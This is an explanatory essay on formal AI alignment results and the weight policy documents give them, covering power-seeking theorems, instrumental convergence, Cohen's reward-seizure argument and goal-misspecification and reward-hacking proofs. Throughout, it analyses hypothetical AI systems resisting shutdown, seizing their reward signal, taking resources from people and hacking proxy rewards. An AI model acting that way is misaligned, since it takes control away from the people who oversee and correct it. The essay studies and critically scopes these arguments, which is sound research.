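# Formal alignment results as premises in AI risk estimates and policy documents

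## The formal results, the documents that cite them and the question of weight

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Since about 2015, some researchers have built simple mathematical models of goal-directed agents and reasoned formally about how such agents would behave. They have concluded that these agents would often gather resources, resist shutdown or exploit a badly written goal. The term "formal result" covers theorems about such models and arguments from numbered assumptions. Every formal result has scope conditions, which are the assumptions it needs in order to apply.

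Decision-makers encounter these results in three kinds of document. Probability reports estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, usually by splitting the scenario into steps and assigning each a probability; the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy is a leading example. International scientific assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, summarise research for many governments. Evidence to legislators includes experts' testimony, written submissions and briefings to parliaments and their committees. A common worry in all three is loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Few readers can check a proof, so they rely on the document to state the proof's assumptions.

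### A robot vacuum cleaner as a Markov decision process

Many of the theorems concern a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects reward in the states it visits. For example, the states for a robot vacuum cleaner could be the kitchen, the living room and a cupboard where it switches itself off. Each minute, the robot can stay where it is or drive to either of the other two places, but once it enters the cupboard it stays there. "Markov" means that the effect of an action depends only on where the robot is now, not on how it got there.

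The reward function gives each state a number. Suppose the designers assign 1 point a minute to the kitchen, where the crumbs fall, half a point to the living room and nothing to the cupboard. A policy is a rule saying what the robot does in each state, for instance "from the living room go to the kitchen, and in the kitchen stay". An optimal policy collects the most reward possible. Most models use a discount rate to count later reward for less. At a rate of 0.9, a point one minute away counts as 0.9, a point two minutes away as 0.81, and so on. A robot that crosses from the living room to the kitchen and stays there therefore collects 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, or 9 in total. Staying in the living room is worth 4.5 and going to the cupboard is worth 0, so crossing is optimal. If the household cannot bear the noise and assigns the cupboard 2 points a minute, driving straight into it is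 worth 18, so the optimal policy is to go there and switch off.

The model does not specify where the reward function comes from, and it assumes perfect maximisation. The policies of trained systems are rarely optimal.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which contains the most discussed of the theorems, defines "power" as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from a given state. In the same flat, suppose the three rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, many times over. From the kitchen the robot can always reach the place with the highest reward, which averages 3/4. In the cupboard it can get only the cupboard's reward, which averages 1/2. The robot therefore has more power in the kitchen, but it hasn't taken power from anyone, because the model contains no people. A power-seeking theorem states that, under certain conditions,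 more goals favour keeping options open than favour giving them up.

### Instrumental convergence and two ways for goals to go wrong

The idea behind these theorems is older than the proofs. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard illustration, in the transcript Omohundro (2009) published as *AGI-08 Talk*, is a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. He also expected it to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

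The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and gave it the wording that later authors quote. It holds that attaining certain means would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so these means are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The five means he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Even a machine built only to calculate the decimals of pi would in many situations have a reason to collect matter and energy without limit.

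Bostrom hedged the thesis more than many who cite it. He noted that an agent might rewrite its own goals to make a credible promise, and that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do it or faces rivals of similar strength. He also thought the word "drive" was misleading, since filing a tax return serves most people's goals but nobody has a drive to do it.

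Bostrom's sentence moves from the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals to the claim that the agent will pursue it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates these claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Evidence that power is useful does not establish this, and using "instrumental convergence" for all three claims hides the gap.

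Two further terms describe how an AI system could come to have a goal nobody wanted. Goal misspecification means training or instructing a system with a proxy measure that differs from what its designers want. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low and learned to put a bucket over its head. Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended one in new situations. For example, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Misgeneralisation can happen even when the designers chose the right measure. Thorstad accepts that both problems are real but doubts that they will become catastrophic, partly because many of the examples come from very simple systems.

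### Theorems, numbered arguments, conjectures and intuitions

The "theoretical work" cited in documents about AI risk contains at least four kinds of claim, and a single paper may contain several. The documents often don't distinguish between them.

Turner and colleagues prove, roughly, that when an agent could settle in several different states, most reward functions make it optimal in the long run to avoid any particular terminal state, such as the one that represents shutdown. No experiment could overturn this result, because it follows by proof from its definitions and conditions. The proof has no bearing on whether a given AI system resembles an optimal policy in a finite Markov decision process, which remains an open question.

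An argument from numbered assumptions can look just as rigorous on the page. The computer scientist Michael Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, builds on an earlier paper of his with six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent that plans far ahead in an unfamiliar environment:

1. It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
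2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical device that delivers it, as opposed to the outcome its designers had in mind.
4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. It can probably beat a weaker agent at any game it is possible to win.

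Cohen concludes from these six assumptions that the agent would seize control of its own reward signal and that everyone would die as a result. Several of the assumptions contain the word "likely" or "probably", and all of them are claims about machines that do not yet exist. Even if the reasoning is valid, the conclusion can be no more certain than the six assumptions together.

After their theorems, Turner and colleagues "conjecture", without proving it, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. They concede that they do not yet have a formal account of whether seeking power, in their sense, usually takes power away from others, or under what conditions it would. Anyone who cites the paper for the claim that AI systems will take resources from people is therefore citing a conjecture. Turner and colleagues also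 expected their conclusions to hold beyond optimal policies, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later proved versions for a wide range of other decision-making procedures.

An intuition has no proof and no list of conditions. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the chess robot argument to a single conditional sentence and remarked that his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily. The sentence is persuasive and may well be right, but a reader cannot tell from it when the reasoning fails. Bostrom's more careful version assumes a goal that "extends some way into the future", and a robot that cared only about its current game would have no reason to survive past the last move.

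*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) aims to prove mathematically what earlier arguments, which it calls "primarily philosophical", had claimed. It models an agent that spends resources across separate regions of a universe and concludes that Omohundro and Bostrom were right, "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality". A summary of the paper can easily omit that condition.

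### What a result does in a document

A formal result cited in a document can be a premise that the conclusion needs, support for such a premise, or an illustration that the writer could drop. A reader can tell which by checking how much of the conclusion still holds without the result.

Cohen's essay, written for a prize competition, needs a formal result as a premise. He adds up the ways in which humanity might survive very advanced AI. He gives up to a 48 per cent chance that human institutions stop anyone from deploying the dangerous kind, a 3 per cent chance that almost nobody runs such agents carelessly, and a 10 per cent chance that every agent the careless do run happens to break at least one of the six assumptions. The sum is 61 per cent, which leaves 39 per cent for catastrophe. Cohen calls these figures deliberately optimistic, and he adds them as though the routes to survival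 never overlapped. Only the formal argument makes the 39 per cent a chance that everyone dies, rather than just a chance that somebody builds an agent that meets all six assumptions.

A formal result can support a premise without being essential to it. One of the six premises in Carlsmith's case is that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. A power-seeking theorem could make that premise somewhat more credible, as could informal reasoning about goals or experiments on trained systems. A reader who rejected the theorem would have to lower the premise's probability only by the amount the theorem had contributed.

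Omohundro's talk relies on a formal result much more for one conclusion than for another. The result is the expected utility theorem from economics, which he summarised as saying that an agent must act as if it maximised the expected value of some scoring of outcomes, or others can exploit it. He used it to argue that self-improving systems of every design would converge on the behaviour of a rational economic agent. That conclusion depends heavily on the theorem, and Bostrom gives a reason for caution about this type of reasoning: an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs. Omohundro's claim that a chess robot would resist being unplugged hardly depends on the theorem. His one-sentence version of that argument leaves the theorem out and assumes only that the robot acts on a lasting goal.

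### Weight, and the conditions a reader never sees

The evidential weight of a result is how much learning of it should change the probability someone gives to a claim, which depends partly on what that person already believed. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's arguments obvious. Such a reader has little reason to raise their estimate because a proof exists. Turner and colleagues also had in mind sceptics who suspect that people who talk of power-seeking machines are merely projecting human instincts onto software. Those sceptics learn something new when the tendency appears in a model that has no instincts.

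The weight a formal result deserves also depends on its conditions, which tend to be given in less detail when the result is retold. For the argument behind Cohen's essay, the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, written for the general public, gives the conclusion "subject to several assumptions" without listing all six. The researchers' own popular article, The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, mentions "a handful of plausible assumptions". In the essay, Cohen goes through the assumptions one at a time. He allows a 40 per cent chance that the second fails for at least two in five of the very advanced agents that incautious developers would run, and a 30 per cent chance that the fourth fails for at least three in ten. A legislator who had read only the popular article would not learn that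 Cohen had put odds on the assumptions failing.

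## Working out what a power-seeking theorem proves

"Power", "options" and "most" have narrower meanings in a power-seeking theorem than in ordinary speech, so anyone checking a claim that relies on such a theorem has to replace these words with the theorem's definitions. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is the place to start, because most of the later theorems extend it. Turner and colleagues put the paper online in 2019 and published it at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so writers cite it under either year.

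### Power as an average over goals

The robot vacuum cleaner had more power in the kitchen (3/4) than in the cupboard where it switches itself off (1/2). Those numbers come from a formula, in which s is the agent's current state, γ is the discount rate and R is a reward function:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the maximum total discounted reward under R that the agent can collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent already occupies, because the agent had no control over starting there. The fraction in front rescales the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

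If the discount rate is 0.9 and one random draw gives the cupboard a reward of 0.6 points a minute, V is 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 and so on, which adds up to 6 because the robot can never leave. Subtracting the first 0.6 leaves 5.4, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.6 again. The cupboard's power is therefore its average reward across draws, which is 1/2. The same calculation gives 3/4 for the kitchen.

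One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to a state with at least as much power as the other does. The comparison is relative, so a robot that stays in the kitchen counts as seeking more power than one that drives into the cupboard.

The result also depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only reward function gives 1 point to the cupboard and 0 to every other state, the cupboard has as much power as any state can have. Turner and colleagues therefore proved a statement about "most" cases, because open-ended states do not always have more power.

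Optimal policies do not always seek power. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Turner imagined someone with a teleporter that reaches every place on Earth but one. Upgrading it to reach the last place would increase that person's power, but for almost any destination it is better to go there at once. An appendix to the paper gives a small model of such a case. One action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet when rewards are random, the higher-power action is optimal only a third of the time.

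### When one set of options contains a copy of another

Turner and colleagues describe an agent's options by recording, for each policy it could follow, how often it would visit each state, with later visits counting for less. Each distinct record is one option. The robot in the cupboard has only one, because it stays put under every policy.

The proof requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller set, not just to have more options. This means it must be possible to turn every record in the smaller set into a record in the larger one by swapping the labels of some pairs of states.

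The paper's main example is a tiny world with three ways out of the starting point:

- One way leads to permanent shutdown.
- Another leads to a left-hand room with two spots. The agent can stay for good in only one of them, and can use the other only by going back and forth.
- The last leads to a right-hand room, also with two spots, and the agent can stay in either.

If we swap the labels on the left with those on the right, everything the agent could do in the left-hand room becomes something it could do in the right-hand room. The reverse is not true, because nothing on the left corresponds to staying in the second right-hand spot. With random rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 0.9, power is 1/2 in shutdown, about 0.59 in the left-hand room and 2/3 in the right-hand room.

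The theorem applies only if every pattern of movement in the smaller region has an exact counterpart in the larger one, even when the larger region plainly offers more. On AXRP, Turner called this "a pretty delicate graphical requirement". Other formal approaches have a similar limit. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) concludes that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power.

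### What "most reward functions" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so nobody can count how many favour each option. Turner and colleagues instead start from one reward function and list every version that results from shuffling its rewards among the states, which they call an orbit. "Most reward functions favour option B over option A" means that in every orbit, at least as many versions favour B as favour A.

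"Most" can therefore mean exactly half. Turner and colleagues also prove that "most" means more than half in at least one orbit when the larger set of options includes an additional option that matters.

They compare the count to a vote in which every version in the orbit has one vote. They add in a footnote that some versions may be more likely than others to occur in practice, but the definition counts rare and common versions equally.

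Even if most versions give the right-hand room more power than the left, and most give the left-hand room more power than shutdown, most versions may not rank all three in that order, because the two majorities may not contain the same versions.

With these definitions, Turner and colleagues prove that if one state's options contain a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most reward functions. They also consider an agent that must choose between two separate regions, with no other way into either. If the options in one region contain a copy of the options in the other, entering the region with more options is optimal for most reward functions. Both results hold at every discount rate.

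The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. That average depends only on the states or cycles where the agent ends up, which makes the matching condition easier to meet. If the agent could settle permanently in any of several states, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else.

Most reward functions would have a robot avoid staying forever in any single state, whether that state is shutdown or the exact centre of a room. But a robot can pass through the centre of a room and it can't leave shutdown, so a policy that doesn't end in shutdown must never enter it.

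The proof compares one end state with several, so its result depends on how the modeller represents shutdown. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, each "game over" screen shows the final position, so a player who survives longer can reach thousands of different endings. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same blank screen. Turner replied that agents maximising average reward would then have no particular tendency to stay alive.

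### Shutdown against three ways of continuing

Suppose the robot does not discount future rewards and earns points only for where it ends up. It can drive into the cupboard and switch off, or it can continue and settle in one of three rooms, the kitchen, the living room or the bedroom. These four final outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in some order, and the robot chooses the one worth 4.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the rewards. If the cupboard has the 4, the other three numbers can go to the rooms in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. Shutdown is therefore best in 6 assignments and continuing is best in 18.

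The general proof reaches this kind of result by swapping rewards. One assignment that favours shutdown gives the cupboard 4, the kitchen 3, the living room 2 and the bedroom 1. Swapping the rewards of the cupboard and the kitchen produces an assignment that favours continuing. Every shutdown-favouring assignment has a partner of this kind, and no two have the same partner, so at least as many assignments favour continuing as favour shutdown. The cupboard's reward can also be swapped with the living room's or the bedroom's, which gives each of the 6 shutdown-favouring assignments three partners, or 18 in all. The 2021 paper establishes only that at least as many assignments favour continuing, not that three times as many do. Turner and Tadepalli proved the general rule behind the three-to-one ratio in 2022.

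So far the example contains no probabilities. If all 24 assignments are equally likely, the robot continues with probability 18/24, or 75 per cent. Now suppose that training makes the 6 shutdown-favouring assignments 90 per cent likely in total, or 15 per cent each. The other 18 share the remaining 10 per cent, or a little under 0.6 per cent each.

| Outcome worth 4 points | Number of assignments | Probability if all are equally likely | Probability after training |
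|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard (shutdown) | 6 | 25% | 90% |
| Kitchen | 6 | 25% | 3.3% |
| Living room | 6 | 25% | 3.3% |
| Bedroom | 6 | 25% | 3.3% |

After training, the robot shuts down nine times in ten. The theorem still holds, because 18 assignments still favour continuing and 6 favour shutdown.

The theorem also covers probability distributions over reward functions, including the trained robot's, but its result is again a count of cases. Shuffling the outcomes in the trained distribution gives an orbit of four distributions. One makes the cupboard 90 per cent likely to be best, and the others do the same for the kitchen, the living room and the bedroom. The robot will probably continue under the last three, so continuing has a three-to-one majority, even though training produced the distribution that favours the cupboard.

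The count becomes a probability if nothing distinguishes the outcomes in advance, for instance if each reward is an independent draw from the same distribution. Shuffling the rewards among the outcomes then leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the orbit has one member and continuing must be at least as probable as shutting down. A document that cites the theorem to support a probability needs an assumption of this sort.

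Turner and colleagues write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions, but they acknowledge that "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function". They add that designers may still find it hard to specify one without bad incentives. Thorstad is more sceptical and argues that we can learn little about how any particular agent will behave from a count over relabellings. Which of them is right depends on how training selects goals, and the 2021 model does not include training.

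### From avoiding shutdown to taking resources

The conjecture about taking resources is in the paper's discussion section, where Turner and colleagues imagine designers trying to deactivate a misbehaving agent. They write that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". In the next sentence, they extrapolate from their results and conjecture that optimal policies with a discount rate near 1 would seek power "by accumulating resources" at other agents' expense.

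The model lacks several things needed to prove that an AI would gather resources, take power from people or resist shutdown. A state in the theorems is only a label, so nothing measures energy, money or computing equipment. The model has one agent, so there is nobody else whose options could shrink. The shutdown result is about long-run average reward, and the paper leaves the connection with discount rates slightly below 1 to future work. In the robot example, nobody is trying to switch the robot off. It chooses between the cupboard and the rooms, and if it settles in the kitchen, it has avoided shutdown without resisting anyone.

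Turner and colleagues state in their conclusion that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". Turner said on the AXRP podcast that the paper alone should not significantly change beliefs about real-world risk. Writers who need the conjecture can still use it if they call it a conjecture and give a separate reason to believe it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved an earlier theorem about resources. Writers date their paper to 2015 or 2016 because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, announced it in *New paper* (2015) before the workshop version came out. In the paper's model, an agent chooses the strategy with the highest total utility across the regions of a universe, and extra resources never make it worse off. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, can extract more resources there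 than it uses, and can use those resources to get a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. If the agent cares a little about the region, the result still holds as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

This proof does cover taking resources, but it assumes that the agent is indifferent to the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not count how many goals would make an agent indifferent, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an AI system to be indifferent to the place where people live. Using a toy example, they argue that an agent that did care about that place would still be unlikely to satisfy the people in it, because it would reshape the place to suit its own preferences, and human preferences are complicated and independent of those. Their agent is close to omniscient, and they say the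 model is not suited to predicting when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way.

### Replacing optimality with retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the assumption of perfect maximisation. Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes a setting and returns the probability of choosing from option set A or option set B. The setting might be a reward function or anything else whose parts can be rearranged.

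A procedure is retargetable from A to B if some shuffle turns every setting favouring A into a setting favouring B. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if there are n such shuffles, and they never produce the same setting twice, then every orbit has at least n times as many settings favouring B as settings favouring A. In the example with the cupboard and the three rooms, n is 3.

The condition is very easy to meet. Suppose Pac-Man can die, survive with a cherry or survive with an apple. One of the paper's procedures takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting, and chooses death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. This procedure is retargetable. So is one that ignores its setting and picks one of the three endings at random, since two of the three involve survival. The theorem covers both procedures, although neither has a goal of any kind. It does not apply to a procedure that chooses death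 whatever its setting, because that procedure is not retargetable.

The weaker condition makes the theorem much more general, but it also lets "tends to seek power" describe a system that isn't trying to do anything. To conclude that an AI system will pursue power strategically, a writer has to show separately that the system plans.

The prediction also depends on whether the settings give rewards to moves or to final outcomes. The paper discusses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has five possible opening moves. Suppose climbing down the ladder is the only one that avoids death. If the settings give rewards to moves, those that favour one of the four fatal moves outnumber those that favour the ladder by at least four to one, so the agent usually dies. If the settings give rewards to final outcomes, most of them favour the ladder, because surviving leads to many more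 outcomes. Both counts are correct, but they lead to opposite predictions. Turner and Tadepalli therefore say their results seem less worrying for agents that are retargetable only over actions.

A learning algorithm is retargetable to the extent that changing the reward changes the behaviour it learns. DQN, an early algorithm for learning Atari games, explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so designers cannot retarget it by changing the rewards for items in other rooms. They can probably retarget Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better. Turner and Tadepalli infer that more impressive training methods will tend to be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. Their theorem does not establish this, and they describe parts of the reasoning as speculation. They also do not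 yet see how to apply the theorem to environments that have infinitely many states and are only partly observable.

The 2022 theorem still counts settings without accounting for how likely each one is. A retargetable robot trained as in the cupboard example would also shut down nine times in ten. The theorem also requires the shuffled settings to belong to the set under consideration, which is easy to overlook. If the set contains only goals that training could produce, and shuffling produces goals outside it, the proof no longer works.

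### Restricting the count to goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals that fit an agent's training. They point out that training shapes an agent's goals, so a result about all possible reward functions does not immediately show what a trained agent will do.

They divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. A goal is compatible with training if the agent's action in every visited state is the best one according to that goal. Their example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both compatible with training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

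Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent arrives in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it can't get from there to any state it saw in training. Shuffling the rewards of the unseen states then doesn't change which actions were best during training, so every shuffled goal is still compatible. This satisfies the condition that shuffled goals stay within the set, so the 2022 theorem applies.

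The model also treats shutdown differently from the 2021 paper, where a shut-down agent keeps collecting the shutdown state's reward forever. Here it collects that reward only once. If the agent can keep returning to a state, it collects that state's reward on each visit, and the state counts towards n if the discounted number of visits is more than one. For example, at a discount rate of 0.9, a state where the agent could stay forever counts if it is at most 22 steps away.

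Krakovna and Kramar conclude that if n states qualify, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals. This minimum is 3/4 with three such states, as in the cupboard example, and 99 per cent with 99.

To get from this fraction to what an agent will probably do, they need an assumption about how likely each goal is. In their introduction, they assume that the learned goal is "uniformly drawn from the training-compatible goal set", which makes every compatible goal equally likely. The list of assumptions in their conclusion has only "randomly chosen", which a reader could take to allow some goals to be much more likely than others. The abstract mentions "some simplifying assumptions" and then reports a proof that "the agent is likely to avoid shutdown". A document that quoted only that last phrase would give readers a probability without the assumption it depends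 on.

The rewards have no upper limit, so they cannot be drawn uniformly. The argument still works if all the versions within each orbit are equally likely. But even that is a strong claim about training, because it means that nothing the agent learned makes it more likely to value shutdown than to value any other state it has never seen.

Suppose the cupboard and the three rooms are all in a part of the flat that the robot never visited in training. Under the uniform assumption, it continues with at least 75 per cent probability. But perhaps the robot learned to value being switched off when its work is finished, and this carries over to unfamiliar rooms, so that shutdown-favouring goals are 90 per cent likely. Every one of those goals may be compatible with its training, and the count of goals would be unchanged, but the prediction would be wrong. Training could also make shutdown-favouring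 goals rarer than the uniform assumption implies, in which case the theorem would understate the danger.

Krakovna and Kramar's result is therefore closer to a claim about real systems than the earlier theorems are, but a writer who uses it has to defend an assumption about which of the goals compatible with training a system will learn. Krakovna and Kramar call for research into how likely their assumptions are to hold.

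### Scope conditions by paper

A writer who applies one of these results to AI systems needs a reason to think that each condition in its column holds for those systems, at least roughly. Without such a reason, the writer should present the condition as an assumption.

| Scope condition | Turner and colleagues | *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* | Krakovna and Kramar | Benson-Tilsen and Soares |
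|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite states | Yes | Not required by the main theorem | Yes | Yes |
| Type of agent | Optimal; for the shutdown result, it maximises long-run average reward | Retargetable, whether or not it is optimal | Learns a goal and acts optimally for it, with a high discount rate | Chooses the strategy with the highest utility |
| Symmetry of options | The larger set must contain an exact copy of the smaller | Shuffling the setting must switch the choice from A to B | Comes from swapping the rewards of shutdown and a state the agent can revisit | None; the region must yield more resources than the agent spends there |
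| Shutdown as a single end state | Yes, with several other places to settle | Not required in general; death is one outcome against two in the Pac-Man example | Yes; the agent collects its reward only once, and no reward is negative | The theorems do not cover shutdown |
| Distribution over goals | Any; "most" is a count within each orbit, not a probability | Any; also a count within each orbit | Uniform over the goals compatible with training | None; the agent is indifferent to the region, or cares about it only a little |
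| Treatment of training | None | Can treat a training method as the procedure, but the claim that better methods are more retargetable is unproved | Training fixes which actions are best in the states visited; the new situation leads only to unseen states | None |

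## Working out what a goal-misspecification result proves

Goal-misspecification results concern what happens when an agent pursues a proxy for what people want. Documents about AI risk cite three of these results for much the same warning, but one proves unlimited loss under strict conditions, another proves only that a proxy could mislead, and the third is not a theorem.

### A budget shared between two things people value

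*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell 2021, usually cited as 2020) models a human who builds a robot to improve the world. The human values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources limit how much of them the world can have at once. The human cannot list every attribute, so the robot's proxy objective covers only some of them, and the robot maximizes that proxy within the resource limits.

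The smallest version has two attributes, a and b. Let the true value be ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the one before. The budget limits a + b to 10, and the proxy is a alone. Suppose the robot takes from b only when it has no spare resources left.

| Stage | a (the proxy) | b | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
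| The budget binds | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| The robot takes from b | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Almost no b left | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Less still | 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The rise from 1.39 to 2.77 depends on the 6 units that are unused at the start, which let the robot add to a without taking from b. If the world had started at (5, 5), with nothing to spare, its value would have been 3.22, the most this budget allows, and any increase in the proxy would have lowered that value.

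The fall in true value after (8, 2) depends on both the shared budget and diminishing returns. At that point, increasing a adds value at a rate of 1/8, but displacing b reduces it at a rate of 1/2. If the true value were simply a + b, it would rise from 4 to 10 and then stay at 10 however much further the robot increased a.

The fall without limit also requires that nothing stop b from approaching zero. If a law or a physical obstacle kept b at 0.5 or more, the robot would end at (9.5, 0.5), where the value is 1.56. That is well below the peak, but people would still be better off than before they built the robot.

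### What the theorem requires

The general theorem gives conditions under which this pattern must occur. It requires that, for every level of value u, the set of physically possible world states worth at least u be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Because the set is bounded, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds for every u if and only if, for every u, optimising any continuous, increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually brings true value down to u or below whenever the lower limit of any one omitted attribute is low enough. The budget example meets the condition exactly if we measure both attributes on a logarithmic scale, because the model lets attributes fall without limit, as the logarithm of b does when b approaches zero.

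The lower limit depends on how bad an outcome the writer has in mind. In the example, value can end below −4 only if b can fall below about 0.002. The theorem therefore implies that, for any level of harm, an omitted attribute with enough room to fall would produce it, but not that every incomplete proxy ruins every world.

The result holds for any optimisation method, provided that the robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be and nobody changes the proxy in the meantime. It does not establish how long the robot takes to reach that point.

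The paper's example is a content recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their proxy includes only the first two. The true value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. True value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began, but these equations limit the loss. The two omitted attributes end at zero and the other two at about 7.1 each, so the total is about 14.1 against a best possible 20. A document that cites the paper for "arbitrarily low" value is citing the theorem, and the recommender example does not illustrate that part of it.

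### Remedies that remove a condition

In the second half of the paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell change the assumptions and get better outcomes. One remedy is to stop the robot from altering any attribute the proxy omits. In the budget example, b then stays at 2, and the robot stops at (8, 2) with a value of 2.77. They concede that this is hard to build because the designers would have to protect a large set of attributes they could not list.

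Their other remedy lets the human replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This is not enough by itself, because a robot that optimizes only attribute a might destroy a huge amount of attribute b for a tiny gain in a. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. They therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces other attributes only to free resources for the proxy.

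The human can then keep choosing the attributes that currently matter most. At (8, 2) another unit of b is worth four times as much as another unit of a, so the human makes b the proxy. The robot moves back to (5, 5), where utility is 3.22, and the human switches it off. For this to work, the human must know which attributes currently matter most, and the robot must not change the world faster than the human can respond. The robot also must not interfere with the human's ability to change the proxy, and arguments about shutdown resistance give reasons to doubt this last condition.

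### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether an imperfect proxy can be safe no matter how an agent optimises it. NeurIPS published the paper as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, so documents may cite it under either title.

Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if one policy can have a higher expected score than another on the proxy but a lower one on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and an agent that improves its expected proxy score can never lower its expected true reward.

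In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms.

The two-room proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails. It averages half a point on both the proxy and the true reward. Another policy always cleans only the kitchen, which scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the coin-toss policy higher and the true reward ranks it lower, so the proxy is hackable.

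Skalse and colleagues prove that proxy rewards are generally hackable in finite Markov decision processes. If the agent can follow any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same score.

The proof is geometric. A policy's expected score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so every reward function has a fixed direction of improvement in the space of those frequencies. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises the expected score under one and lowers it under the other, and random policies make any small change possible.

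Summaries tend to omit one of the two cases. The paper's abstract states that two reward functions can be unhackable only if one is constant, which omits the case of identical rankings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which proposes a different definition of reward hacking, omits the constant case. Writers should cite the statement in the body of the original paper.

Restricting the set of policies helps only if the restriction is severe. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because policies can still be varied slightly in every direction. For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy always exists outside the two uninteresting cases. However, their proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, so designers would already need to know the true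 reward to use this method.

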